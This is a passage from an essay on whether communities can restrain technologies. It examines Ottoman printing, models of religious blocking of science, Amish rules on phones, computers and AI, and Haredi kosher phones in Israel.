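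Critics of Mechanize accept that economic pressure is powerful but deny that it determines everything. The Cosmos Institute replied that people have steered technology before and that belief in inevitability is closer to faith than to law. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that Mechanize treats humanity's poor ability to coordinate as fixed, when it could improve. Kulveit's point is logically sound, but it gives no reason to expect that improvement in time for any particular technology.

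### Held back, or not worth building?

Sceptics can object that many supposedly restrained technologies were unprofitable or immature. Maas himself says that cost helped end the nuclear-powered aircraft. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as likely to be the cause. Human cloning is probably the most widely cited example of successful restraint, and Sandberg thinks the bans have held simply because very few people want it.

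AI Impacts accepts part of this objection. It says the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who would have profited. Getting a vaccine two months earlier could have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer much more. A company gives up less when it forgoes a benefit to the public than when it forgoes its own profits.

The best reply is that resistance can keep a technology immature. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper to build as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but nobody can do so without experiments. A historian who looked only at the final cost or the missing evidence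 would wrongly conclude that opposition had made no difference.

A better test is to compare places where people had access to the same technology but different attitudes to it. Nuclear power is much more acceptable in France than in Italy, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the Italian ban. But the comparison also supports the view that objectors cannot hold back a technology for everyone, since Italian voters did not stop the French from building reactors.

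### Printing in Arabic script

The Ottoman Empire seems a good test of religious restraint. European printers ran more than 110 presses by 1480, about three decades after Gutenberg's invention. Ottoman Muslims printed very little in Arabic script, which they used for Turkish as well as Arabic, until İbrahim Müteferrika set up a press in Istanbul in the 1720s. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin trace the delay to the sultans' dependence on the clergy.

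A sultan could collect more tax if people thought he had a right to rule. Religious scholars and judges encouraged that belief through sermons and legal opinions. Their authority depended on teaching in person, because a student had to read a text aloud to a teacher and show that he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. Printing might therefore have made the empire richer while leaving the sultan with a smaller share of the wealth. The three economists express this in a formula:

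ruler's revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

S₀ is the surplus the economy produces with the old technology. θ (theta) measures how freely people may use the new one, from 1 for a complete ban up to some maximum for full use. β₀ is the share of the surplus the ruler would collect if the new technology did not affect his legitimacy. γ (gamma) is the technology's effect on that legitimacy, positive if it strengthens him and negative if it weakens him.

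Suppose full use would triple the surplus, so the maximum θ is 3. The ruler does best to allow full use if γ is above −1/3, ban the technology if γ is below −1, and allow only some uses in between. At γ = −0.5, for example, his best choice is θ = 2, which brings in about 21% more revenue than a ban and 10% more than full use.

This explains why the same rulers adopted guns quickly. Firearms helped sultans conquer territory and frighten people into paying tax, which raised both the surplus and the sultan's share of it. General hostility to new things cannot explain the difference. The theory also fits the treatment of minorities. Jewish printers had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenian printers in the 1560s, but their books did not compete with Muslim teachers. In Europe, rulers already relied less on the Church for their legitimacy, and a printer in trouble could move to a neighbouring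 state.

By the eighteenth century the Ottoman clergy had lost much of their standing. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families, and sultans relied more on local notables. Printing had become less dangerous to the ruler, and in 1726 Müteferrika got permission to print, though not on religious subjects. The government lifted that restriction in 1802.

However, the Ottomans may never have formally banned printing. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II forbade it in 1485 and Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the order was authentic. A writer mentioned it in 1911, but another soon objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Coşgel and colleagues infer that some severe restriction existed anyway, because Müteferrika needed permission to print, and the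 permission included a promise that printing would be "unveiled like a bride".

The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), traces the story that Ottoman sultans banned print to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans picked up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that Europeans wanted to explain Ottoman inadequacy. She thinks scholars who no longer believe in the ban but still ask why Ottomans did not print are making the same mistake, because they still expect print to transform any society that adopts it.

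Other explanations are possible. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists opposition from scribes, a weak market for printed books and the difficulty of printing Arabic letters. According to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, Ottomans were familiar with print but kept choosing manuscripts until the late nineteenth century. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) cites Müteferrika and a European writer, who both reported that in the second half of the seventeenth century Ottomans had discussed introducing the technology, so the subject was apparently not forbidden.

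The low output of books after 1726 is probably the best evidence that law was not the only obstacle. Printers published only 33 books in the rest of the century, 17 of them by Müteferrika. Coşgel and colleagues can point out that officials still restricted who could print and what, but if many readers had been waiting for printed books, printers would probably have published more than 33. Historians commonly put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% as late as the early nineteenth century. Output grew quickly only after the state founded its own press in 1831. Six new presses produced 278 books in the following decade.

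Low demand combined with some official restriction fits the evidence better than a religious ban lasting 240 years. The legitimacy theory could still explain the restrictions, but it probably explains less of the delay than its authors claim. The delay also did not stop presses in Italy and Paris from printing in Arabic script long before Müteferrika, and in 1588 the sultan allowed two Italian merchants to import books.

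### How belief, government and innovation affect one another

*Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) offers a more general model of when a state will block new knowledge for religious reasons. In the model, scientists keep making discoveries that raise productivity, but some contradict religious doctrine and weaken belief. The government can let such a discovery spread or spend resources to suppress it. Religious leaders can also spend resources to "repair" the doctrine so that it fits the discovery. For example, church authorities banned some of Aristotle's works in the twelfth century, but theologians later reconciled his philosophy with Christianity.

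The government's choice depends on who holds power. The population consists of four groups, the religious rich, the religious poor, the secular rich and the secular poor, which form alliances. Whoever wins decides whether to block discoveries, and later how to divide public money between secular and religious purposes. The next generation inherits the resulting levels of knowledge and belief. Blocking science therefore preserves a religious population that is more likely to support blocking in future, while allowing science may lead to a more secular population with less reason to block anything.

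Over time, societies in the model settle into one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Government | Religious leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Western-European" | Lets discoveries spread | Do little to adapt | Science advances and belief declines |
| "Theocratic" | Blocks threatening discoveries | Have no need to adapt | Knowledge stagnates and belief stays very strong |
| "American" | Lets discoveries spread but favours religion in taxes or law | Revise doctrine | Science advances and belief stays fairly stable |

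Bénabou and colleagues also estimate how often a society would move between patterns. In each 25-year generation, a society that starts in the American pattern has a 17% chance of becoming more secular and a 20% chance of becoming more theocratic. Most of these moves are partial, and the chance of reaching the state where the government blocks discoveries is only 5%. But a society in that state has an 80% chance of still being there a generation later, so it would stay for about 125 years on average. These numbers come from a simplified version of the model, not from a count of what countries have done.

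Inequality can make blocking more likely. As the gap between rich and poor grows in the American pattern, rich and poor believers have more reason to form an alliance, because the rich want lower taxes and the poor want protection for their faith. The alliance then begins to block ideas that threaten belief. Religious campaigns could therefore succeed without a majority who care mainly about religion.

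The main statistical evidence is that more religious countries, and more religious American states, produce fewer patents per person. The relationship remains after controls for the usual explanations of patenting, but it does not show that religion caused governments to block anything. Scientific work might weaken belief, or some other difference between places might affect both belief and patenting. Low patenting also need not mean restraint, since a religious region could produce few patents but use everyone else's inventions.

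Another problem is that the paper's table of historical cases presents the Ottoman printing ban of 1515, with its death penalty, as an established fact. A better example is the Catholic prosecution of scientists such as Galileo, which the table links to a decline of innovation in Catholic countries and a shift of the Scientific Revolution to Protestant northern Europe. That would be large-scale displacement, in which the restriction harmed Catholic countries but did not stop the science.

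The model is also more about ideas than machines, as Bénabou and colleagues acknowledge. Heliocentrism contradicted what the Church taught about the universe, whereas the Amish object to a telephone in the kitchen because of what it might do to the family. A scholar cannot solve that problem by reinterpreting a text, although a community might solve it by putting the telephone in a shed.

### Control, substitutes and rivals

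Much of the disagreement is about who controls a technology, whether people have a substitute, and whether rivals carry on. On control, Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places. The table applies these three questions to cases the two sides rely on.

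| Technology | Who could stop it | Substitute | Did others continue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | The national government | Coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity | Yes | Italy banned it |
| Printing in Arabic script | The sultan, within the empire | Manuscripts | Yes, in Europe | Rare in the empire until the nineteenth century |
| Geoengineering | Governments and a small scientific community | Cutting emissions | Hardly | Few experiments and no large-scale use |
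| Nuclear weapons | States, by limiting access to materials | None of similar power | Yes | Most programmes ended, but several states have arsenals |
| Strong encryption | Nobody, once the software was online | None as secure | Yes | American controls collapsed |

A technology seems much easier to hold back when it has substitutes. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because other fuels could heat the same homes, and that nuclear weapons are the real test because nothing else is nearly as powerful. The Ottoman case fits this argument, since readers without printed books still had manuscripts, but an army without guns had no good alternative. Maas would object to leaving out such old examples. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he argues that premodern societies are evidence about what is possible, and that people who dismiss them risk making their theory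 impossible to refute.

The two sides read the nuclear weapons record differently because they judge success by different standards. Maas emphasises that most governments that considered a bomb did not end up with one, while Barnett and colleagues emphasise that many countries built one and kept adding to their stockpiles. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of war can reasonably count fewer nuclear states as progress, even if some remain.

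Religious objectors may find partial success less satisfying than other objectors do. If a technology moves to another country, someone who feared what it would do to her town has achieved a good deal, but someone who believes the act itself is wrong, whoever does it, has gained very little.

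## How the Amish decide, and whether their limits hold

The Amish try to restrict technology only for their own members, so the test of their limits is whether those members follow them. That depends on how their churches make rules and what happens to members who break them.

### How a church makes a rule

An Amish church district is a congregation of a few dozen families who worship in one another's homes. Each district sets its own rules, and no single authority governs them all, according to the Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. Roads mark the boundaries, and a district divides when it grows too large. A family belongs to the district where it lives, so a district's reputation can affect house prices, according to Amish America's *When An Amish Church Divides*. Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026)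 lists 3,229 districts in the United States, up from 2,317 in 2017. The average district has about 130 people, including children.

Bishops, ministers and deacons lead Amish churches. Members nominate men whom they consider good examples of Amish life, and the church chooses among them by lot. Each church district's rules on dress, work and machinery are called its *Ordnung*, German for "order". Most of these rules are unwritten, and members learn them by living under them.

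Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, described to Quartz how a district deals with a new tool. No rule forbids an invention in advance, so a man who is fed up with his axe might buy a chainsaw and get nothing worse than stern looks from his neighbours. Every six months the district holds a council meeting, where members discuss whether they want chainsaws. They consider how the tool might affect the things they value and what they think of the man who has been using it. Then they can vote to accept or reject it. By then they have watched one of their own use the tool for months, and may have watched outsiders use it for years.

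The church also celebrates communion twice a year, and bishops traditionally deal with defiant members beforehand. During a dispute over evangelical beliefs in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, one Amish man told Christianity Today that as many as 12 more excommunications could follow before communion.

Many decisions are compromises. In the 1960s and 1970s, American safety rules began to require dairy farmers to stir and chill their milk and deliver it every day. Some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese instead. Others thought dairy farming too important to lose, so they built refrigeration systems that ran on propane instead of grid electricity. Because they would not work on Sunday, they persuaded local wholesalers to collect the milk twice on Saturday.

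The Ordnung binds only people who have promised to keep it, which they do at baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Before then, the community may overlook a good deal. Wetmore describes teenagers who work at McDonald's, or who buy a used car and park it behind the barn to spare their parents embarrassment. A young person who decides against baptism loses some contact and support but can still come home for birthdays. A baptised member who leaves faces excommunication and shunning, which often isolates people from their families completely, according to *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002). Someone with doubts therefore has good reason to leave before baptism.

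### A century of argument about the telephone

Bell Telephone service reached Lancaster in the late 1870s. According to Zimmerman Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003), promoters founded fourteen telephone companies in the county between 1898 and 1912, with farmers among their main targets. Some Amish families put phones in their homes, as other farmers did. The phones were on party lines, so several farms shared a wire and could listen to one another's calls.

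*Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes an Old Order Amish man who begins his account of what went wrong around 1910 with two women talking about a third. The Lancaster Amish then banned telephones from their homes, in 1909 or 1910 depending on the source. The church also split in 1910 and lost a fifth of its members. Old Order Amish people remember the telephone as a principal issue in the split, but they keep few written records, and retelling may have simplified a dispute with several causes. According to Zimmerman Umble's *Holding the Line*, local Mennonites, who belong to a related tradition, had avoided a split in 1907 by allowing phones to everyone except the clergy.

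The ban probably had other reasons besides gossip. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* adds that a phone was a direct line to the outside world and offered too much convenience. Zimmerman Umble also argued that calls weakened the custom of visiting, which helps the Amish maintain their standards. Unlike a caller, a visitor sees how a family dresses and what is in the house, so on this view a phone in the kitchen would have made the other rules harder to enforce.

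The ban covered phones in the home, so families shared a phone in a small outdoor shed, or shanty. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) reports that Amish and Old Order Mennonite families in one Maryland county had built at least 12 shanties, including one in a rusted oil tank and one in a former chicken coop. Some bishops later allowed phones in places of business. Amish America's *Not An Outhouse* describes a phone in a wood shop about 25 yards from the family's house.

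Mobile phones made it pointless to keep telephones away from the house. Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who spent three years in Amish communities, visited a settlement where about 100 construction crews left each day for work. Many members already had cell phones, but several ministers wanted them to stop using them because private texts could lead to affairs and smartphones gave access to pornography. In response, the settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. The mobile version sits in a plywood case and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts or reach the internet, it is a nuisance to carry, and the whole crew can hear the conversation.

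Ministers hoped the device would make personal cell phones unnecessary. Ems does not report how many people gave theirs up, but she repeatedly met Amish people who owned cell phones against their church's rules. A phone in a pocket is hidden from neighbours, unlike the wire that ran to a farmhouse in 1910.

### Riding in cars and redesigning computers

Amish people may ride in a car that somebody else owns and drives, but they have to find a driver first, so they can't leave whenever they like. Wetmore gives the example of running out of eggs. Someone with a car can drive to the store, while someone with a buggy would lose half a day on the trip and is more likely to ask a neighbour. When Wetmore asked one Amish man why he didn't use cars, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore said he didn't.

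Wetmore says that a community that accepts cars or television is no longer Amish. This makes the long Amish history without cars weaker evidence that their limits hold than it seems. Elizabethtown College's counts leave out car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish, so a church that accepts cars drops out of the count. A fair test of the rule would also count everyone who has moved to a car-driving church.

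The usual compromise on computers is to remove functions. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite in Lancaster County, has sold a "plain computer" to Amish and Mennonite businesses since about 2004. It has word processing, spreadsheets, accounting and design software, but no internet connection, music or games, and buyers cannot add programs. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he estimated sales at 400 a year. Hoover said he wanted every unit to be identical, because his children would use an ordinary computer in ways he knew nothing about.

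Hoover admits he never asked the church for permission. Some communities banned the machine for being too close to the computer world. More often, he said, communities accepted it, became dissatisfied with its limits, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". Hoover is a salesman recalling his competitors, but he has 20 years of experience with customers. His account suggests that a restricted device can be a step towards the unrestricted one.

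### Do strict churches keep more of their children?

In and around Holmes County, Ohio, stricter Amish churches keep more of their children, as we would expect if limits on technology help a church to last. The figures below come from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's study of the settlement, as reported in Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* An affiliation is a group of districts with similar rules and a shared history.

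| Affiliation | Limits on technology | Children who stay Amish | Active in farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | Stricter than Old Order | 97% | 6% |
| Old Order | Intermediate | 86% | 10% |
| New Order | Generally looser | 60% | 15% |

Donald Kraybill and other researchers found a similar pattern more widely. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6% of young people leave the most traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive. *Amish Population Pyramids*, by Colyer, Stein and colleagues, used the 2010 Holmes County directory to compare the ages of members. The Andy Weaver and Old Order churches had the age structure of a fast-growing population, while the New Order churches had that of a stationary one. The exact comparison depends on how researchers group the districts. Petrovich's *More than Forty Affiliations?*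 argues for six major affiliations, while Kraybill and two co-authors count at least 40.

These studies compare churches that differ in much more than technology. The Andy Weaver churches grew out of a 1952 dispute over shunning. They defended strict shunning, while the members who opposed it broke away and later aligned with the Old Order majority. The two sides used similar technology for the next thirty years. Old Order churches then adopted milking machines, field tractors and portable generators, while the Andy Weaver churches did not allow even bicycles or power mowers. High retention could therefore be due to strict shunning, strict limits on technology, or both. But shunning applies only to baptised members, so it cannot directly stop a teenager from leaving before baptism.

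Lancaster could help separate the two explanations, because its churches combine strict shunning with much more technology. Interviews with 61 Lancaster women in 1962 and 1972 indicated that fewer than 10% of their children had left. The sample is too small and too old to settle the question, but it is some evidence that a church can accept a lot of machinery and still keep most of its young people.

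Kraybill offers another explanation. Conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, and their rules make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Children in progressive churches already live much like members of similar churches that allow cars, so leaving changes less for them. Greksa and Korbin also note that some families move to another settlement to find a stricter or looser Ordnung, so strict churches may have more members who already liked strictness.

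Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 directory for the Amish around Geauga County, Ohio, to compare how many people from different birth years had left the Amish. The directory covered 3,768 adult children from 674 families. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The oldest group contained only 181 people, and some who appeared to have left may still have been Amish in another settlement. But researchers found a similar fall in northern Indiana, from about 18% to 5%.

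During the same decades the Amish became less isolated. The share of Geauga men who farmed fell from 31% in 1973 to 17% in 1993, and many took factory jobs, for which the church would once have excommunicated them. Retention rose while the churches were relaxing this important rule. Greksa and Korbin suggest that it rose because the outside world changed even faster, which made Amish life more distinctive even as it became less strict.

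Wang (2015) comes closest to an experiment. In 1972, the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from compulsory high school, which allowed the churches to enforce their own ban on it. Wang used the decision to test a theory that treats a church as a club, in which demanding rules drive away less committed people and so benefit those who remain. More people left immediately after the decision, and the ban helped to exclude those who would have weakened the group. The ban might have raised retention later, but partly by changing who was left to raise the next generation. It cannot explain the whole fall in Geauga's rate of leaving, because people born there between 1938 and 1947, most of whom chose whether to stay well before 1972, had already left at little more than half the rate of the oldest group.

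Leaving also ran in families. In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60% of families where the eldest child had left, compared with 15% where the eldest stayed. Just 22 of the 674 families accounted for 37% of leavers. *Religious rules as a means of strengthening family ties* (Choy, 2020) finds that Amish punishments prevent children from leaving, and that the children of richer parents are less likely to go.

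Strictness probably raises retention, mainly by making it harder to leave and keeping the outside world unfamiliar. There is little evidence that a ban on any one device would have this effect by itself.

### Business, solar power and schism

In the Holmes County figures, the affiliation with the fewest farmers keeps the most children, the opposite of the pattern Juniewicz described across Amish groups. The Geauga figures are also reassuring about the move away from farming. At least one child had left the Amish in 15% of farming families and 23% of other families, but men in unusual occupations accounted for the difference. Families of factory and construction workers lost children slightly less often than farming families did, but that difference was not statistically significant.

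The pattern was different in Lancaster, where research by Ericksen and colleagues, cited by Greksa and Korbin, found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times more likely to leave the Amish than the children of farmers. Ericksen (1980) described an Amish community whose belief in tilling the soil was under pressure from population growth and rising land prices. Farming may have been more important to Amish identity in Lancaster, or the difference may reflect the earlier date of the research.

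Leaving the farm also changes what people want to buy. Michigan Public reported in 2013 that the Amish were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them were running businesses. A deli owner in Lancaster County who did his accounts with pencil and paper told the broadcaster he would love to have QuickBooks, an accounting program.

New technology can change a rule's effects even when the rule stays the same. One Old Order church in Holmes County, for example, forbids members to connect their homes to the electrical grid but allows solar-generated electricity. The rule still works if its purpose was to avoid a physical link to the outside world, but cheap panels and batteries steadily weaken it if the purpose was to limit what people could plug in at home. There is no good count of Amish homes with solar power, so it is hard to say how far this has gone.

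Many Amish churches tolerate phones they officially forbid. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, calls this "The Unspoken Deal" in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*. Ministers preach against cell phones and the internet but do little to stop business owners from using them. In return, the owners keep their devices in out-of-the-way places, choose simplified models or ask non-Amish employees to operate them. A spokesman for the Lancaster bishops was less relaxed. In Amish America's *Here comes Bishop Yoder…call me back later!*, he worried that some people no longer respected church authority as they should.

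When a church cannot agree, it may divide. Hoover told The Inquirer that he expects "a big split" in Lancaster, where he says the Amish have found loopholes for smartphones. But The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish* (2025) reports strong resistance to smartphones in the same county. Anabaptist Historians' *Digital Mennonites* describes a survey of forty Old Order women there, in which none had a smartphone and 8% had ever browsed the internet. Both accounts may be right, since business owners have more use for a smartphone than most of these women, and people who break a rule may not admit it to a researcher.

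Technology causes fewer Amish schisms than outsiders might expect. Modern farm equipment divided the Lancaster Amish in 1966, but the New Order churches in Ohio began with disputes over tobacco, alcohol, courtship and evangelical faith, according to Amish America's *The New Order Amish in Lancaster County*. Evangelical theology was also central to a 2005 schism described in *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* (2013). When a church does split over technology, its limits can look more durable than they are, because the people who opposed them leave and the stricter church keeps its rule.

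### ChatGPT in Holmes County

In May 2026, New York Magazine published Erik German's report on AI among the Old Order Amish of Holmes County. Most of the users he quotes belong to the Wengerd family. Daniel Wengerd, a business owner and minister, used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine's note. His cousin Ian, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, began testing ChatGPT soon after it came out. Amish businesses used AI for help with emails and contracts and to track production.

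Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. His church bans smartphones and he had no computer nearby, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on a flip phone and spoke to the chatbot, according to Amish America.

None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone. According to Dupré, their internet access went through Christian filtering services and was almost entirely restricted to work. John Wengerd, 19, said he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens. The separation between work and home still kept chatbots out of his home life, as the phone shanty kept the telephone out of the house.

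Daniel had taken part in his church's decisions to ban smartphones and social media and to allow flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet. German describes objections to devices and social media, not to AI itself. A stricter church that forbids computers would exclude most AI without discussing it. But Lewis's call shows a weakness in rules about devices. A church could allow flip phones because they had no internet, but the same phones can now reach a chatbot. Churches that want to keep AI out may have to make a rule about the service, which would be much harder to enforce than a rule about what people carry.

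The story is good evidence that some baptised Amish, including a minister, use AI and will say so to a reporter. It is poor evidence of how many do, because German calls the family "one clan of early adopters" and Holmes County has large, business-minded churches. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimated from his own judgement rather than a survey that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. An Amish reader commented on Amish America's post that the phone number was "unheard of" to her.

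One visit also can't show whether these businesses need AI. Ian said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, but that shows a need for computers and email at least as much as for chatbots. The story was also too early to show what the churches will decide. According to Wetmore, it is normal for a few members to try something before the church has ruled on it.

### "Amistics" and whether others could copy it

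Some writers think outsiders should learn from the way the Amish choose technology, even if they make different choices. The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to use. Brian Boyd borrows the word in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis. He argues that Americans usually adopt a technology first and work out its ethics afterwards, and that a community should instead decide how it wants to live and then ask which kinds of AI would help.

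Boyd thinks the group that decides should be larger than a household and smaller than humanity. His most practical example is a circle of parents who agree to limit screens. A child's complaint that everyone else has a phone is less persuasive if her friends don't have one. He also proposes separate AI systems that each draw on one moral tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism, instead of a single system meant to represent everyone.

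Wetmore thinks non-Amish people already set some limits of this kind when they ban phones from the dinner table. Ems recommends deciding collectively how to use smartphones, social media and AI, paying as much attention to social arrangements as to the devices. Neither treats the Amish as a complete model. Ems points to their limited schooling and medicine, strict gender roles and the damage shunning can do, and says nobody could simply transplant the Amish approach into modern life.

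The main objection is that the method depends on conditions most people lack. An Amish district is small enough for members to know who bought a chainsaw. Its members share a faith and have taken a vow, and they may lose their families if they break it. A parents' group can only disapprove, and any family can leave without penalty. Boyd concedes that the "we" his method needs is often missing, and answers that people must rebuild communities first. This is reasonable advice, but it makes Amistics much slower than choosing an AI policy for a school.

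The difficulty of leaving also harms some members. Smith (2026) reported from Holmes County, in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders*, that Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, told more than 100 fellow Amish that church leaders often make abuse victims who speak out suffer further. One Amish bishop faces a criminal charge for allegedly failing to report suspected abuse. People who want the discipline without the closed authority behind it would need another way to enforce their rules.

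The Amish rely heavily on the society whose habits they refuse. They sell to its customers, use its hospitals when seriously ill and, because they are pacifists, leave national defence to it. Wetmore says they "use us as an experiment" and adopt a technology only after seeing what it did to others. A country could copy this by waiting for other countries, but the whole world could not, because somebody has to go first. Waiting also protects people only from a technology they can keep out of their own lives. Boyd wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which no parish or parents' group could achieve for itself, and he suggests putting pressure on elected representatives instead.

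### Telling erosion from adaptation

Scholars disagree about whether phones and the internet are weakening Amish life or only changing it. The psychologist Charles Jantzi suggested in 2017 that social media might be a "fatal error". Ems is more optimistic and sees even discreet smartphone use as a way of showing respect for shared values. Weaver-Zercher says this is like being told that his son respects his values by breaking the rules only when nobody is looking. Still, he thinks the Amish will survive, with the strictest groups rejecting smartphones and the rest accepting them to varying degrees.

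To tell erosion from adaptation, researchers would need to look at more than the number of devices.

| What to look at | Adaptation | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The church openly changes it after discussion | The rule stays the same while most members ignore it |
| Where people use the device | At work, or in a shared place | At home, alone |
| Decisions on new technology | The church still rejects some things after a trial | Every trial ends in acceptance |
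| What the rule was protecting | Members still visit and rely on one another | Visiting and mutual help decline |
| Leaving | About as common as before | More common, including moves to car-driving churches |

By these measures the evidence is mixed. The black-box phone and John Wengerd's evenings with the chickens look like adaptation, but the cell phones Ems kept finding in churches with rules against them look like erosion, especially if ministers no longer expect anyone to give them up.

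The data on leaving would be the easiest to collect. Researchers could repeat the Geauga study with people born after 2000 and compare districts that tolerated smartphones early with those that tolerated them late or not at all. If leaving rose first in the early districts, phones would be a likely cause. Even if it did not rise, the limits could still have eroded, because a church might keep nearly all its children while they spend their evenings online instead of visiting. Only a study of how Amish people spend their time could detect that.

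## Whether refusal can hold against a technology people need every day

The Haredim are a harder test of refusal than the Amish because most of them live in cities and depend on services that have moved online. In Israel, 38% of Haredim live in Jerusalem or Bnei Brak, a city next to Tel Aviv, and about three-quarters live in 12 cities, according to Cahaner and Malach. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* reported that among Haredim who were online in 2020, 88% used the internet for email, 62% for banking, 58% for work and 56% for government services.

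### How a phone number shows who is complying

Israel's Haredi rabbis first banned the internet outright, then relaxed the ban in stages. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 analysis from the Israeli security research institute INSS, says they began by letting certain individuals go online to earn a living. Later they accepted filtered connections for home computers, and in 2014 two leading rabbis permitted filtered mobile internet for work. Rabbis still told people to use it as little as possible, and never in public.

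The rabbis set up the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with mobile companies to produce a "kosher" phone, one fit for an observant Jew. It makes calls but has no internet, text messages, camera, video or radio. The committee also blocks calls to numbers it considers unacceptable. People who need more for work can get an approved phone with email, WhatsApp and a list of permitted websites.

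Kosher lines have their own range of numbers, so anyone who receives a call or is given a number can tell whether the phone is supervised. Amish ministers have no such way of knowing who carries a smartphone. *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a 2022 commentary from the Jewish People Policy Institute, says that Haredi schools turn away the children of people with ordinary numbers, and that such families find it harder to arrange marriages. It reports that 84% of Haredi adults have kosher phones.

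The commentary is hostile to the committee and accuses it of blocking even medical clinics and the Health Ministry. During a dispute over blocked hotlines in early 2026, one phone company told The Jerusalem Post that the committee alone decides which numbers to block.

American Haredim rely on filtering companies and schools instead. In May 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, to hear rabbis denounce the internet. Keene credits the rally with creating a small industry in filtered devices and phones without browsers, though it did not keep Haredim offline. Schools gave people a reason to buy these products. By 2015, the schools of the Skver Hasidim, a group based in New Square, New York, could expel a child whose parents used phones without filters, according to Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023).

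### Israel's attempt to open the market

In August 2020 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, proposed requiring the committee to publish the numbers it blocked, with reasons, and letting customers use a kosher number with any phone. Under the order he issued in 2022, adults could keep their kosher numbers when they switched to a smartphone, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. A kosher number would then no longer prove that its owner had a kosher phone.

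Haredi leaders understood this, and some protests in Jerusalem turned violent. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann, 2025) analysed 1,905 posts that members of a Haredi online forum wrote after Hendel announced the reform. The forum members treated phone numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power as well as a way to identify a line. Some opponents of the reform did not support the committee either. Haredim 10's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* reported that Edelstein, a senior rabbi, thought the committee was neglecting parts of the public and founded a rival certifier to take over when the reform began.

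The High Court suspended the reform shortly before it was due to start in August 2022. Hendel's successor, Shlomo Karhi, promised to cancel it and called it an attempt to interfere with private choices, according to Israel National News' *Yoaz Hendel hands over authority at the Communications Ministry*. A bill to write the committee's control over some 500,000 users into law also advanced in parliament, as Breuer reported in *'Kosher cell phone' bill passes major hurdle in Knesset*. In December 2025, the ministry dropped its plan to make companies close their oldest mobile networks, which would have cut off many kosher phones.

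Both sides in this dispute appealed to freedom. JPPI argues that people born into the community who want to stay have no real choice of phone, while INSS argues that pressure from the state makes Haredim more separatist. The kosher phone has lasted partly because mobile companies, a court and a ministry cooperated with the rabbis, who could not have run the number system alone.

### What the surveys show

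Cahaner and Malach's figures for people aged 20 and over are the longest series on Haredi internet use.

| Years | Haredim online | Other Jewish Israelis online | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% | 70% | 42 |
| 2010–11 | 38% | 76% | 38 |
| 2012–13 | 43% | 78% | 35 |
| 2014–15 | 42% | 83% | 41 |
| 2016–17 | 43% | 88% | 45 |
| 2018–19 | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| 2021–22 | 68% | 94% | 26 |
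| 2023–24 | 69% | 94% | 25 |

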